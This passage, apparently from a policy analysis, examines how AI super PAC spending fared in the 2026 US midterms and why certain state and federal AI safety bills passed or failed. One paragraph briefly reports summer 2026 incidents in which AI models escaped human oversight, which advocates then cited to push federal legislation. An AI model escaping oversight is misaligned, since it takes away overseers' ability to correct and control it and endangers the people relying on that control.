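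Leading the Future became more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for."

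According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group said this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### The November 2026 elections

Industry-backed candidates did badly in the close races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive general election race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of their money came from crypto, so the figure is weaker evidence about AI than the headlines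 suggested.

Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. Public First, which is on the safety side, wants to show Republicans that they can support AI safeguards and win, but these results give it few examples.

Legislators who had written AI bills had mixed results in the midterms. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, although she had opposed SB 1047 and endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who led the House version of the Chip Security Act, lost his seat despite Fairshake's support (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026).

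Neither result shows what voters thought about AI safety, since Wiener was already well known for his work on housing and Huizenga lost in a year when Democrats took control of Congress. But both results change who can help with federal bills. Wiener will arrive in January with more experience negotiating the text of AI safety bills than almost anyone else in the House, and the new majority will choose most of the committee staff.

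### Did expertise decide the outcomes?

Three factors could plausibly explain which AI safety proposals became law: the experts who supplied them, public opinion and AI incidents, and the companies' consent. The table shows five bills with different outcomes.

| Bill | Specialist help | Companies' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Three sponsors | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic came round late | Passed, then vetoed |
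| GAIN AI Act, Congress, 2025 | Possibly a Horizon fellow | Nvidia opposed it; Microsoft supported it | Passed the Senate, then dropped |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Three sponsors | Anthropic supported it; trade groups opposed it | Signed without audits |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Encode, the Secure AI Project and the author's own knowledge | Developers edited drafts; some investors fought it | Signed, then weakened |
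| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Secure AI Project | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Signed with audits |

Expertise cannot explain why some of these bills succeeded and others failed, because nearly all of them had plenty of expert help. SB 1047 probably had the most outside help, but it was the only one of the four state bills that a governor vetoed. Experts wrote all of the Center for AI Policy's model bill, but no member of Congress introduced it.

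Expertise explains what the successful bills contain much better than it explains why they passed. Specialists had already prepared details that voters had not asked for, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations and a list of ten subjects for a safety framework, and legislators then copied these details from one another. Without the specialists, Illinois might still have passed an AI law in 2026, but the law would probably have been quite different.

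### Public opinion and AI incidents

Public concern about AI was high throughout this period. In 2025, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Bloomberg Government. Californians had favoured SB 1047 by a wide margin in the fairest poll on it, but Newsom vetoed the bill, which is easy for a governor to do when the majority does not feel strongly about the issue.

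By 2026 many people felt strongly about AI, but mostly about data centres rather than AI safety. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says this anger helped Democrats win. None of the three state safety laws would stop a data centre or lower an electricity bill, so the backlash can't explain their contents, but it may have made legislators keener to vote for any bill that restrained AI companies.

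The incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight came too late to explain the state laws. They happened in the summer of 2026, after California and New York had enacted their laws and Illinois legislators had passed theirs. Their timing fits the federal effort better. Twenty organisations cited them in a September letter to the Senate's leaders, and the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency powers, followed in November.

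Some of the industry has changed its tone too. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, which had mocked SB 1047 as "speculative fiction," asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A trade group that expects regulation has good reason to help design it, so the change could reflect the incidents, the election result or both.

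### What the companies would accept

Whether companies accepted a bill best explains what happened to it. SB 1047 had the most powerful opponents and failed. SB 53 became law after Wiener removed its audit requirement to satisfy opponents. The Illinois bill kept its audit requirement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. In Congress, Nvidia's opposition helped defeat the GAIN AI Act after the Senate had passed it.

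Company consent does not fully explain which bills became law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor sided with the companies and vetoed it. In Illinois, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and other technology trade groups opposed the bill and failed to stop it. The developers that the law would cover seem to have had more influence than the investors.

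Industry consent to a bill can also have other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic probably found the Illinois bill easier to accept because California and New York had already passed similar laws. Transformer reports that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, expressed support for SB 315 only after it had passed.
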